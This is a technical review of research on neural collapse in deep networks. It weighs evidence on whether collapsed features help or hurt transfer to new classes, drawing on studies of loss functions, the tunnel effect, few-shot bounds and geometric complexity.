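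In regression, a network predicts numbers instead of classes. With squared error and t target numbers, the gradient on the features is Wᵀ(prediction − target), a combination of only t weight vectors. The coefficients need not sum to zero, so the limit is t directions instead of K − 1. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) tested for this pattern in fully connected networks that imitate controllers for simulated robots, a ResNet18 that predicts speed and steering angle from driving images, and a ResNet34 that estimates age from photographs of faces. In the layers nearest the output, nearly all the variance lay in as many directions as there were targets, which means one direction for the age network.

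These features vary continuously with the target instead of gathering at a few points. Faces of similar ages have similar features, while most variation unrelated to age has disappeared. Collapse required weight decay, as in classification. When several targets could be described by fewer numbers, the collapsed networks used only that smaller number of directions.

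## The case that collapse discards what new tasks need

Classification training shrinks variation that does not help separate the source classes, but a new task may depend on that variation. Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020), in *CrossTransformers*, use the term "supervision collapse" for the loss, in a network trained on labels, of any information that the training task does not require. They introduced the idea to explain why vision systems do badly on new classes with only a few labelled images.

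### An upper limit on accuracy

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran make this argument most clearly in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. Suppose a network is trained on ten equally common kinds of image, as in CIFAR-10, merged into two classes, such as animals and objects. If the network maps every image to one of two points, a classifier built on these features receives only two different inputs. It can therefore give at most two different answers, each correct for at most a tenth of the images. Its accuracy on the original ten kinds cannot exceed 20%, even if the classifier is another deep network.

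The same count limits accuracy to K/M for K source classes and M equally common target classes. This limit is severe when there are few source classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and a target task of 196 car models, K/M is greater than 1, so the limit does not restrict accuracy. Accuracy then depends on which points the network maps the target classes to. If it maps most car models to its point for "sports car", no classifier can tell those models apart from these features.

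The argument assumes exact collapse on new images, which the same paper finds does not happen. The 20% figure is therefore a limiting case, and experiments are needed to show whether partial collapse does some of the same damage.

### Fine-tuning from successive checkpoints

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran tested this by pretraining networks on merged classes. They pretrained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST digits labelled only as odd or even, and a ResNet18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images from eight classes, labelled only as animals or objects. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint saved during pretraining to distinguish the ten digits or the eight image classes, using 500 new training images for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. On both datasets, checkpoints with less variance within the merged classes tended to reach lower test accuracy after fine-tuning.

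This result fits the view that collapse harms transfer, but it does not test the 20% limit, which applies to frozen features. Fine-tuning changed the whole network, so the experiment shows only that the more collapsed networks were worse starting points. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran left out linear probes because the probes transferred much worse than fine-tuning did.

Collapse is also confounded with training length, because the checkpoints for each dataset came from a single training run and the more collapsed ones had trained for longer. Long training can make a network a worse starting point for other reasons. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), networks trained to convergence on a random half of a dataset, and then on all of it, generalized worse than networks trained on all of it from the start. Both phases used the same classes, so the loss of subclasses cannot explain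 that gap. The MNIST result is also imprecise, because the test set had only 100 images and the reported accuracy is the best over all the learning rates tried.

### Nine losses compared on ImageNet

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) provide much stronger evidence in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses, tuning each loss separately. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on the last-layer features for eight other datasets: Food-101, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Birdsnap (500 bird species), SUN397 (scenes), Stanford Cars (196 models), Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog) and Oxford Flowers (102 species).

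The baseline is softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss. Four of the alternatives add a constraint to it:

- Label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1.
- Dropout sets random features to zero during training.
- Extra weight decay penalizes large weights in the final layer.
- The logit penalty penalizes large scores.

Logit normalization rescales each image's vector of class scores to a fixed length. Cosine softmax scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the features and that class's weight vector. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and squared error fits the scores to fixed targets.

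All eight alternatives to plain softmax made the features worse for most new tasks, even though all but squared error gave a statistically significant improvement on ImageNet. Cosine softmax raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.9%, but a linear probe on its features reached 36.7% on Cars, compared with 60.3% for plain softmax.

To explain the pattern, Kornblith and colleagues measured class separation:

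R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance between all examples)

The distance between two feature vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. R² is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart as images in general, and 1 if every class has collapsed to a point. For balanced classes and features rescaled to unit length, the ratio-of-traces version of NC1, which is the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance, equals 1/R² − 1. This ratio is 1.87 for softmax, 0.56 for cosine softmax and 0.18 for squared error.

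| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation R² | Cars, linear probe (%) | Pets, linear probe (%) | Average of eight datasets after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Logit normalization | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 85.2 |
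| Extra weight decay | 77.7 | 0.572 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Losses that separated the classes more produced features that transferred worse, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between class separation (R²) and average accuracy on the new datasets. But logit normalization separated the classes less than the logit penalty did, and its features still did worse on Cars, so the losses must also differ in other ways that affect transfer.

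Several checks supported the main result. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which does not depend on a linear boundary, was also less accurate on Cars with cosine softmax features (19.0%) than with softmax features (28.9%). With Inception v3, a different architecture, linear probe accuracy fell from 64.4% with softmax to 38.0% with cosine softmax. On chest X-rays, which are very different from ImageNet photographs, softmax features were the best or tied for the best on all five conditions in the larger of two test sets.

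Training length was a possible confound here too, because softmax trained for 146 epochs and the other losses for 152 to 196. But the differences in class separation appeared early, and the ranking of the losses changed little. When Kornblith and colleagues tested the features every six epochs, softmax led throughout training on every dataset except Pets and SUN397; on SUN397 it tied with sigmoid.

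None of these networks was close to full collapse. Training accuracy was between 91.6% and 93.6%, well below the 99.6% at which Papyan and colleagues place the start of the terminal phase on ImageNet. NC1, computed with the pseudo-inverse formula, was 21.2 for softmax and 2.7 for the logit penalty. The study therefore compares degrees of variability collapse and suggests that harm to frozen features begins long before the features of a class converge to a single point.

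### Changing the temperature of a single loss

Comparing different losses changes many things at once. Cosine softmax allows a narrower test, because its temperature, a number that divides every cosine before the softmax step, can be varied on its own. If the 999 wrong classes of ImageNet all have the same score, the correct class reaches a probability of one half when its score is ln 999, or about 6.9, above theirs. That requires a gap between the cosines of only 0.07 at a temperature of 0.01, but 0.55 at 0.08. At the higher temperature, the features must therefore align much more closely with the weight vector of their own class, which leaves less room for differences within the class.

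Kornblith and colleagues trained networks at eight temperatures from 0.01 to 0.08. As the temperature increased, class separation rose steadily from 0.236 to 0.770, while linear-probe accuracy fell from 62.9% to 25.7% on Cars and from 93.6% to 63.2% on Flowers. Features learned at the lowest temperature did better on Cars and Birdsnap than features learned with plain softmax, even though ImageNet accuracy was only 74.9%.

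From 0.04 upward, ImageNet accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 77.6%, while accuracy on Cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Networks that are equally good at the source task can therefore differ greatly in how well their features transfer.

Source accuracy can also rise without greater class separation. AutoAugment, a stronger form of data augmentation, raised the ImageNet accuracy of softmax networks from 77.0% to 77.7% but left R², the measure of separation, almost unchanged (0.349 and 0.353).

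### The exception when classes overlap

Moderately greater separation helped only on Pets, where label smoothing reached 92.9%, compared with 92.0% for softmax. Kornblith and colleagues point out that 25 of the 37 breeds in Pets are also ImageNet classes, so a network that retains little beyond the ImageNet class still retains most of what the task needs.

They measured this overlap by translating each ImageNet class into a single target class, choosing the best possible translation, and checking how often a softmax network's ImageNet prediction then gave the right answer. If a network mapped each new image exactly to the point for the class it predicts, a classifier on the features could only translate one class into another. The translation accuracy is therefore roughly the accuracy that would remain if the features of the target images collapsed fully.

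| Target dataset | Classes shared with ImageNet | Translation only (%) | Softmax features (%) | Cosine softmax features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0 of 196 | 4.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 |
| Birdsnap | 11 of 500 | 7.0 | 55.4 | 45.4 |
| Food-101 | 7 of 101 | 15.4 | 74.6 | 62.0 |
| SUN397 | 39 of 397 | 20.2 | 62.0 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61 of 100 | 34.6 | 76.9 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 of 10 | 65.1 | 92.4 | 89.9 |
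| Pets | 25 of 37 | 71.2 | 92.0 | 91.1 |

Most of a linear probe's accuracy on Cars thus comes from variation that the ImageNet label does not capture. The drop in accuracy from switching to cosine softmax also shrinks as the overlap with ImageNet grows, from 23.6 points on Cars to 0.9 on Pets. High initial accuracy on Pets and CIFAR-10 cannot be the only reason, because Flowers started at 94.0%, shares only one class with ImageNet, and lost more than 18 points.

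Kornblith and colleagues also tested the extreme case, in which the target classes are the same as the source classes. They trained a new 1,000-class linear classifier on 40,000 ImageNet images that the networks had not seen in pretraining. The ranking reversed, and softmax features did worst. Features with high class separation are therefore specialized to the classes the network trained on, not worse in general.

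*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives a simple version of the mechanism for a two-layer network after one gradient step on a squared-error loss. With two balanced training classes, the step makes the network more sensitive to one input direction, β, which is the difference between the two classes' average inputs. For a new class with average input μ, the sign of β·μ shows which training class it resembles, and a larger size of β·μ means the new class clusters more tightly. As these sizes grow, two new classes become easier to separate if their β·μ values have opposite signs and harder to separate if the signs match.

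In this model, a network that has learned to distinguish dogs from cars gets better at telling wolves from vans and worse at telling wolves from foxes. Inputs that do not differ along β remain only as distinguishable as the random starting weights made them. The analysis stops after one training step, so it does not describe the late phase in which neural collapse appears, but it does show that training can merge some new classes while separating others.

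### What fine-tuning recovers

The main counterargument comes from the same study, in which Kornblith and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network on each target dataset. The nine losses then gave average accuracies between 85.1% and 86.4%, and the best loss beat softmax by only 0.2 points, which was not significant. The recovery was clearest with squared error. A linear probe on its features reached 15.3% on Cars, but fine-tuning the same backbone reached 91.4%, about the same as softmax (91.3%). A clear gap remained on SUN397, where cosine softmax reached 56.9% and softmax 63.4%, and this accounts for most of the difference between their averages.

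Kornblith and colleagues compared networks layer by layer to find out why the gaps nearly vanished. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same images. Networks trained with different losses were very similar through most of their depth and differed consistently only in the last third, where fine-tuning changes the layers most. The earlier layers still carried the features the new task needed, and fine-tuning could retrain the late layers to use them.

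This result limits the case against collapse mostly to frozen features. That limit depends on having enough labels, because the target datasets had 2,040 to 75,750 training images and each network trained on them for 20,000 steps. The result does not show that fine-tuning can repair collapsed features with ten labelled images per class.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran did see differences after fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with this result. They trained their networks on only two source classes and continued far beyond the point of fitting the data, so the collapse may have reached earlier layers, as their measurements on MNIST suggest it can. Their target training sets were also smaller, at 500 and 10,000 images. Long training itself could also explain the differences, and the two experiments do not show which explanation is right.

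### Whether the information is erased or hard to read

Exact collapse erases the differences within a class, but small differences may remain in a nearly collapsed network. Suppose two subclasses sit at +δ and −δ along some direction, with random variation of size s around each. How well a linear probe can separate them depends on the ratio δ/s. If training shrinks δ and s by the same factor, the class looks more collapsed, but the subclasses are as separable as before.

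But the probe then needs larger weights. If δ shrinks by a factor of 100, the weights must grow by the same factor to give the same scores, which makes an L2 penalty 10,000 times larger. A heavily penalized probe, or one trained for only a few steps, will fail to detect the difference even though it is there.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that features can retain much of the information about differences within a class even when they have collapsed by the usual measures. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its features collapsed by those measures. They then reduced the features of each pair to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together, and split them into two clusters without using the original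 class labels. A linear classifier trained to predict these clusters from the original features identified the ten original classes with more than 93% accuracy on test images, whereas exact collapse to five points would have limited accuracy to 50%. The result was about as accurate as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

The subclasses still formed visible clusters after 1,000 epochs. Yang and colleagues also found that the ten original classes formed clusters early in training, before the features gathered into five groups. Training on the labels therefore compressed the original clusters without fully removing them.

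But dogs and airplanes are easy to tell apart, and transfer often depends on finer differences. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100 and its 20 official superclasses, each of which groups five similar classes. Only some subclasses remained separate. Buses, trains and pickup trucks stayed apart from bicycles and motorcycles, but bicycles and motorcycles mixed with each other, as did crabs and lobsters. When the classes were grouped randomly in fives, those within each group separated much better. The structure also depended on the architecture. In the experiments with merged CIFAR-10 classes, it appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG.

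Small scale alone probably does not explain the losses that Kornblith and colleagues measured. They chose each probe's penalty from 45 values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁵, so a probe could use large weights where they helped. If training had shrunk all variation within classes by the same factor, the tuned probes should have recovered most of it. The 23.6-point drop on Cars suggests that the useful differences shrank more than the random variation around them. This hurts a linear probe with limited data, even if some trace of the information remains. Fine-tuning avoids the problem because it can start from layers where the differences are still large.

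### The tunnel effect

If earlier layers keep information that the last layer discards, it should be possible to find the depth at which the network starts discarding it. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) looked for this depth by attaching a linear probe to every layer of a trained network. They tested fully connected networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

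The networks divided into two parts. In the first part, called the extractor, each layer made the source classes easier to separate linearly. In the second part, called the tunnel, probe accuracy on the source task hardly improved, but the features became increasingly compressed. The tunnel was defined as starting where a probe first reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. This was layer 4 of 13 in the fully connected network and layer 7 or 8 of 19 in VGG-19. In ResNet-34, it ranged from layer 17 of 34 on CINIC-10 to layer 29 on CIFAR-100.

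To measure compression, Masarczyk and colleagues counted the singular values of the features' covariance matrix that were larger than a thousandth of the largest one. In the fully connected and VGG networks, this count, the numerical rank, fell across the tunnel's layers to about the number of source classes. In VGG-19, examples of each class also moved closer to their class mean while the means moved apart, as in neural collapse. But the rank in the deeper layers of VGG-19 dropped to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps, long before the terminal phase in which neural collapse appears.

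Masarczyk and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted the probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy on the new classes was highest just before the tunnel and fell inside it along with the numerical rank. In ResNet-34, the rank jumps at layer 29, at the end of a group of layers, and accuracy on new data jumps at the same place. When they removed the skip connections, which carry features unchanged past a block of layers, the jump disappeared and accuracy on new data fell further.

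Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They took the extractor from the end of the second task and retrained a linear classifier for the first five classes. The classifier reached 74.4% accuracy when attached directly to the extractor, but only 56.1% when the features first passed through the tunnel saved after the first task. The tunnel removed information that the classifier could have used, even though it had formed while the network was learning these same five classes.

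The number of source classes mattered more than the number of images. Networks trained on fewer classes of CIFAR-100 had longer tunnels and did worse on CIFAR-10, while the tunnel in VGG-19 began at layer 7 for both CIFAR-10 and the much larger CINIC-10. We would expect this from the count of K − 1 directions. Making a fully connected network deeper only lengthened the tunnel, because the extractor kept about the same number of layers.

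Overlap between the training and target classes reduced the harm, as it did for Pets. When Masarczyk and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on several other datasets, accuracy on all of them fell from the start of the tunnel. It fell least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

*Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from largely the same group, reports the relative drop in accuracy on new data between the best layer and the last one in larger networks. With ordinary training, the drop was 64% for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and 29% for ResNet18 on the same data, but only 5% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Taking features from an earlier layer would therefore improve accuracy a lot in the first case and little in the last.

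With the same architecture and dataset, the size of the drop depended on the softmax temperature used in training. Masarczyk and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes the initial scores smaller. The network then has to enlarge its scores before it can make confident predictions, and it does so mainly along a few directions, which come to dominate the features. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the numerical rank of the scores fell from 947 to 128, and the drop on new data grew from 5% to 22%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the rank fell from 99 to 27 and the drop grew from 5% to 50%.

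A higher temperature harmed transfer both in this study and in the cosine softmax experiments, which used a different form of the loss. But ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 had a score rank of 9 at both temperatures, and its drop grew from 29% to 54%. The rank of the scores therefore cannot explain all of the damage. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) tested how widely the tunnel effect holds and what controls its strength.

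## The case that collapse makes features reusable from few labels

The argument for collapse is that features which already ignore most variation within classes make it easier to learn new classes from few labels. Most differences between images are irrelevant to the task, and a small sample, such as five labelled photographs of each new class, is too little to show which ones matter.

Galanti and colleagues developed the argument to explain a surprising result in few-shot learning, where each class has only a handful of labelled examples. Researchers had designed special algorithms for such tasks, but in 2020 Tian et al. and Dhillon et al. found that a new classifier on top of an ordinary pretrained network did about as well, even though the pretraining had not used the target task.

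### Why tight clusters need few labels

A simple few-shot classifier averages the features of the labelled examples in each new class, then assigns every other image to the class with the nearest average. The expected squared distance between the average of n examples and the true centre of the class is Var/n, where Var is the variance of the class.

If two classes have equal variance and their centres are a distance d apart, their CDNV is Var/d². At a CDNV of 0.01, an image typically lies d/10 from its own centre, so one labelled example is enough to estimate that centre well. At a CDNV of 1, that typical distance is d, and an equally good estimate requires 100 labelled examples.

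### Three steps from source images to new classes

A low CDNV on the source training images does not guarantee a low CDNV on classes the network has never seen. Galanti and colleagues use three steps to connect the two and then to connect the CDNV to accuracy.

The first step goes from training images to new images of the same classes. With high probability,

V_new ≤ (V_train + B)(1 + A)²

where V is the CDNV of two source classes. A and B measure how much the features of the training sample differ, in their mean and average squared length, from those of the whole class, relative to the distance between the class means. For networks with bounded weights, both shrink roughly as 1/√m for m training images per class. The theorem allows V_new to stay well above zero at any realistic m, so it is compatible with the finding in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in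 Deep Learning* that features of test images do not fully collapse.

The second step goes from source classes to new ones. Standard learning theory explains why a network that does well on many randomly chosen images also does well on others from the same population. Galanti and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole classes instead of images. If source and target classes are drawn at random from one population, the expected CDNV of two new classes is at most the average over the source classes plus terms of order p/(√l Δ²), where p is the number of features, l is the number of source classes, and Δ is the smallest distance between the means of any two classes in the population. In their experiments, p is 256 and l is at most 64, so p/√l is at least 32. At that size, the theorem explains a trend but guarantees nothing useful about a particular network.

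The third step goes from CDNV to accuracy. Let Y be the distance from an image to the true centre of its class, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be the errors in the estimated centres of that class and a wrong one. By the triangle inequality, the classifier can prefer the wrong class only if 2Y + Z₁ + Z₂ ≥ d. This requires either Y ≥ d/4 or Z₁ + Z₂ ≥ d/2, and neither can happen often if the variance is small compared with d². Adding up the possible mistakes over the k − 1 wrong classes gives

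expected error ≤ 16 (k − 1) V (1 + 1/n)

for k target classes with n labelled examples each and an average CDNV of V.

### What the bound gives in numbers

For 5 classes, 5 examples per class and V = 0.01, the bound is 16 × 4 × 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.77, barely below the 0.80 error of random guessing. Once V exceeds about 0.013, the bound is greater than 1 and gives no information. More labels hardly help, because even with unlimited examples the bound at V = 0.01 only falls to 0.64.

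The bound is weak because it allows for the worst case, in which all the variance of a class lies along the line towards a wrong centre. If the features of each class spread equally in every direction, only a fraction 1/p of the variance lies along any one line, and the factor (1 + 1/n) becomes (1/p + 1/n). With 256 features, the bound in the example falls from 0.77 to 0.13, and with 20 labels per class it falls further, to 0.03. If each class also follows a Gaussian distribution, a third version of the bound is practically zero at V = 0.01.

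The evidence on dimensional collapse shows that trained networks do not spread their features equally in all directions, which violates an assumption behind the useful bound. The general bound is valid but too weak to use. The experiments are better evidence than either bound that collapse makes features reusable from few labels.

### Experiments with 5 to 60 source classes

Galanti and colleagues trained wide residual networks and plain convolutional networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen source classes. The images came from Mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes), EMNIST (an extension of MNIST), and CIFAR-FS and FC-100 (two different splits of the CIFAR-100 classes into source and target classes). They froze each network and fitted a new linear classifier by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They averaged accuracy over 100 random test tasks, each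 with five new classes.

During training, the CDNV fell on both the training images and new images of the source classes. Networks trained on more source classes collapsed less on those classes, which were harder to fit, but collapsed more on the target classes and had better few-shot accuracy. The CDNV was still much higher on the target classes than on the source classes, except on EMNIST.

With the full set of source classes, five labels per class gave 72.0% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet and 81.5% on CIFAR-FS, where guessing would give 20%. One label per class gave 58.1% and 68.8%. These results were competitive with many of the special-purpose algorithms. The general bound guarantees 72% accuracy only when the target CDNV is below 0.004, so the method works in practice under much looser conditions than the theory requires.

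The experiments support the second step, since collapse carried over better to new classes when there were more source classes. They do not show that stronger collapse on a fixed set of source classes improves transfer. Adding source classes weakened collapse on the source classes while strengthening it on the target classes, and it also gave the network more images and more feature directions to keep.

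In two further results, few-shot accuracy also followed collapse on the target classes, which other researchers have used to predict transfer, rather than collapse on the source classes. Lower learning rates tended to produce more collapse on the source classes, less on the target classes, and worse few-shot accuracy, which Galanti and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the source classes. In runs where the learning rate dropped in stages, few-shot accuracy on CIFAR-FS peaked at around step 16,000, soon after the first drop, then declined slightly while the target CDNV rose.

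Galanti and colleagues also tested features from the layer just below the usual one. These features had a higher CDNV and gave lower few-shot accuracy. In the tunnel-effect experiments, by contrast, probes usually did better on earlier layers. Those experiments mostly used networks with ten or fewer source classes, which may partly explain the difference.

### New classes that do not resemble the old ones

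The second step assumes that source and target classes come from the same population. CIFAR-FS satisfies this assumption because it divides the CIFAR-100 classes at random. FC-100 divides the same classes by superclass, so no target class shares a superclass with a source class. With five labels, accuracy was 81.5% on CIFAR-FS and 57.2% on FC-100. The mismatch between source and target classes does not explain the whole gap, because the FC-100 target classes come from only four superclasses, which makes them harder to tell apart.

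Coarse-to-fine transfer violates the assumption more severely, because every target class is part of a source class. Suppose a network trained on dogs and cats places the two class centres 10 apart, with a variance of 1 within each class. The source CDNV is (1 + 1)/(2 × 10²) = 0.01. Half the dogs are beagles and half are poodles, with breed centres 1 apart. The distance between the breed centres accounts for 0.25 of the dogs' total variance of 1, which leaves 0.75 within each breed. The CDNV between the breeds is (0.75 + 0.75)/(2 × 1²) = 0.75.

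If further training shrinks all distances within each source class by a factor of ten, the source CDNV falls a hundredfold, to 0.0001, but the CDNV between the breeds remains 0.75. The breeds are as hard to learn from a few labels as before, even though the network looks far more collapsed.

Under exact collapse, the two breed centres coincide, so Δ is zero and the bound on new classes is infinite. The theory's assumptions exclude that case, so the theory does not conflict with the 20% limit on merged CIFAR-10 classes.

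### Geometric complexity

A later form of the view looks for a property of the network that produces collapse on old and new classes alike. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, propose geometric complexity, which measures how strongly the features respond to small changes in the input:

GC = average over images x of ‖∇h(x)‖²

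Here ∇h(x) is the table of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel, and the squared norm adds up the squares of its entries. The link to collapse is the Poincaré inequality, which holds for many data distributions and limits the variance of a function to a constant c times its average squared derivative. If features change only slowly from one image to the next, images of the same class cannot end up far apart. For k balanced classes with centres at distances d_ij, Munn and colleagues derive

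average CDNV ≤ c × GC/(k − 1) × Σ 1/d_ij², summed over all pairs i ≠ j

The distances have to appear in the bound because a network could otherwise lower its geometric complexity simply by shrinking all its features.

Munn and colleagues trained a VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and a stronger penalty on the weights all lowered the geometric complexity and increased collapse. Penalizing geometric complexity directly had the same effect. They then pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-FS and a VGG-16 on Mini-ImageNet, and the settings that lowered geometric complexity during pretraining also produced more collapse and higher accuracy on the new classes. They call the training on new classes fine-tuning, but their formal setup keeps the backbone fixed and trains only a new classifier.

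Munn and colleagues found more collapse on the source classes at higher learning rates, while Galanti and colleagues found more at lower rates. Both found that higher rates helped on new classes, so that benefit does not depend on source collapse in any simple way.

Munn and colleagues also turn their inequality into a bound on classification error, and in a plot for the VGG-13 the bound lies close to the measured error. This closeness is weaker evidence than it appears, because they estimated c, at about 1,000, from their own results for the same network and dataset. The bound also contains the factor (1/p + 1/n), which Galanti and colleagues proved only for features that spread equally in all directions, but their statement of the bound omits that assumption.

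For new classes, the theory also requires every target class to be a mixture of source classes, as "dog" is when the source classes are breeds. This is the reverse of coarse-to-fine transfer, and Munn and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice. Their experiment on CIFAR-FS does not meet it, because no target class there contains a source class. Lower geometric complexity was still associated with better transfer in that experiment.

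Full collapse would cause problems even under this condition. Suppose the target task is to tell dogs from cats, each made up of ten equally common breeds that were separate source classes. In a simplex ETF, the 20 breeds are 20 equally distant points. Five labelled images of each animal cover at most five of its ten breeds, and an image of any other breed is equally far from every labelled image. The classifier must therefore guess on at least half of the test images, which limits expected accuracy to about 75%. Real networks can exceed this limit because their class means still reflect some similarity between classes.

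### Variance along the axes that separate classes

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, replace total collapse with a weaker requirement. To tell two classes apart by their nearest centre, only the position of an image along the line between the two centres matters. Let u be the unit vector along that line and Σ_i the covariance of class i. The directional CDNV is

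Ṽ_ij = uᵀ Σ_i u / d²

This counts only the variance along the line. In the earlier two-class example, adding an irrelevant lighting feature raised the ordinary CDNV from 0.025 to 0.275 but left the directional CDNV at 0.025.

If the centres are known, an image of class i is misclassified only when it deviates from its own centre by at least d/2 along the line. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result for variables with known variance, limits the probability of this to 4Ṽ/(1 + 4Ṽ), which is less than 4Ṽ. The bound holds even if the features spread more in some directions than in others. Luthra and colleagues also prove that 4 is the smallest possible constant c for a bound of the form cṼ that relies on the variance alone.

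The class centres must be estimated from the few labelled images, and variance in any direction makes the estimates less accurate. The full theorem, which covers ten or more labels per class, therefore adds a correction that depends on the ordinary CDNV. The table gives this correction for two classes of equal variance, in the most favourable case, where all images of a class are equally far from its centre. The CDNV values follow the definition of Galanti and colleagues, which makes them half as large as those of Luthra and colleagues.

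| Labels per class | Correction at CDNV 0.1 | Correction at CDNV 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

At a CDNV of 1, the guarantee depends mainly on the directional CDNV only when there are hundreds of labels per class. In the few-label setting that motivates this view, the accuracy that the theorem can guarantee therefore still depends on total variance.

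Luthra and colleagues measured the directional and ordinary CDNV in networks trained without labels on Mini-ImageNet for 1,000 epochs, using four methods (SimCLR, VICReg, MAE and DINO-v2). The directional CDNV fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.125, while the ordinary CDNV fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while. The same pattern appeared when they grouped the 100 classes into 10 superclasses, so these networks organized both broad and fine classes. With unlimited labels, the final directional values correspond to upper bounds of 11% to 33% on the error in a two-class task.

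They also tested existing pretrained networks on randomly chosen pairs of Mini-ImageNet classes. With a moderate number of labels, the new bound fell below the 50% error of guessing and followed the measured error closely, whereas an earlier bound from 2025 stayed above 50%. The tasks were easy, and the image-only networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains the test classes. The experiment is therefore a better test of the bound than of transfer to unfamiliar classes.

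A second theorem covers several tasks that use the same features. Suppose the colour and shape of objects are independent. If the features used the same direction for both, differences in colour would add variance along the direction that separates shapes, and the directional CDNV for shape would be high. Low values for both tasks therefore require nearly perpendicular directions. For two-class tasks with equally distant centres and a directional CDNV of 1/32, the angle between the two directions must be at least about 69°. As Luthra and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without labels on synthetic images that varied in colour, background, shape and size, the directions for different properties became almost perpendicular.

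This result weakens the case for full collapse, because features that had fully collapsed by colour could not support the shape task at all. Features that serve both tasks must vary with both colour and shape, even though each task needs only one of them.

### Training closer to full collapse

*Neural Collapse by Design* argues the opposite, that ordinary training does not collapse features enough. Cross-entropy can keep falling as features and weights grow longer, so the paper fixes their lengths at 1 so that only their directions matter.

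It compares five ways of training. Cross-entropy is the baseline. ETF + DR fixes the classifier as a simplex ETF and trains only the backbone. NormFace is essentially the cosine softmax loss that Kornblith and colleagues tested. NTCE, one of the paper's two new losses, compares each class's weight vector with all images in the batch. The other, NONL, also leaves images of the same class out of the set that the loss pushes away:

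loss for image i = −log [ exp(w·h_i/τ) / Σ exp(w·h_j/τ) ], summed over images j of other classes

where w is the weight vector of image i's class and τ is the temperature. In NTCE, the sum includes images of the correct class, so the loss partly pushes them away from their own weight vector. NONL removes this conflict.

The paper measured collapse in networks trained on CIFAR-100. It measured transfer separately, with linear probes on eight datasets, including CIFAR-100. In the table, a lower spread and an effective rank closer to 99 mean stronger collapse.

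| Loss | Spread within classes | Effective rank of class means | Cars (%) | Pets (%) | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.05 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| ETF + DR | 0.61 | 94.8 | 9.8 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| NormFace | 0.06 | 96.2 | 29.7 | 69.7 | 68.7 |
| NTCE | 0.05 | 99.0 | 28.1 | 69.4 | 68.3 |
| NONL | 0.06 | 99.0 | 38.1 | 72.9 | 70.7 |

NONL gave the best result on seven of the eight datasets and raised the average by 3.7 points over cross-entropy. The paper presents this as confirmation that collapse improves transfer, but ETF + DR was more collapsed than cross-entropy on both measures and its features transferred 12.4 points worse. NTCE was also slightly more collapsed than NormFace and transferred slightly worse. The table also cannot show that greater collapse caused NONL's advantage, because collapse was measured on CIFAR networks, not on the networks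 used for transfer.

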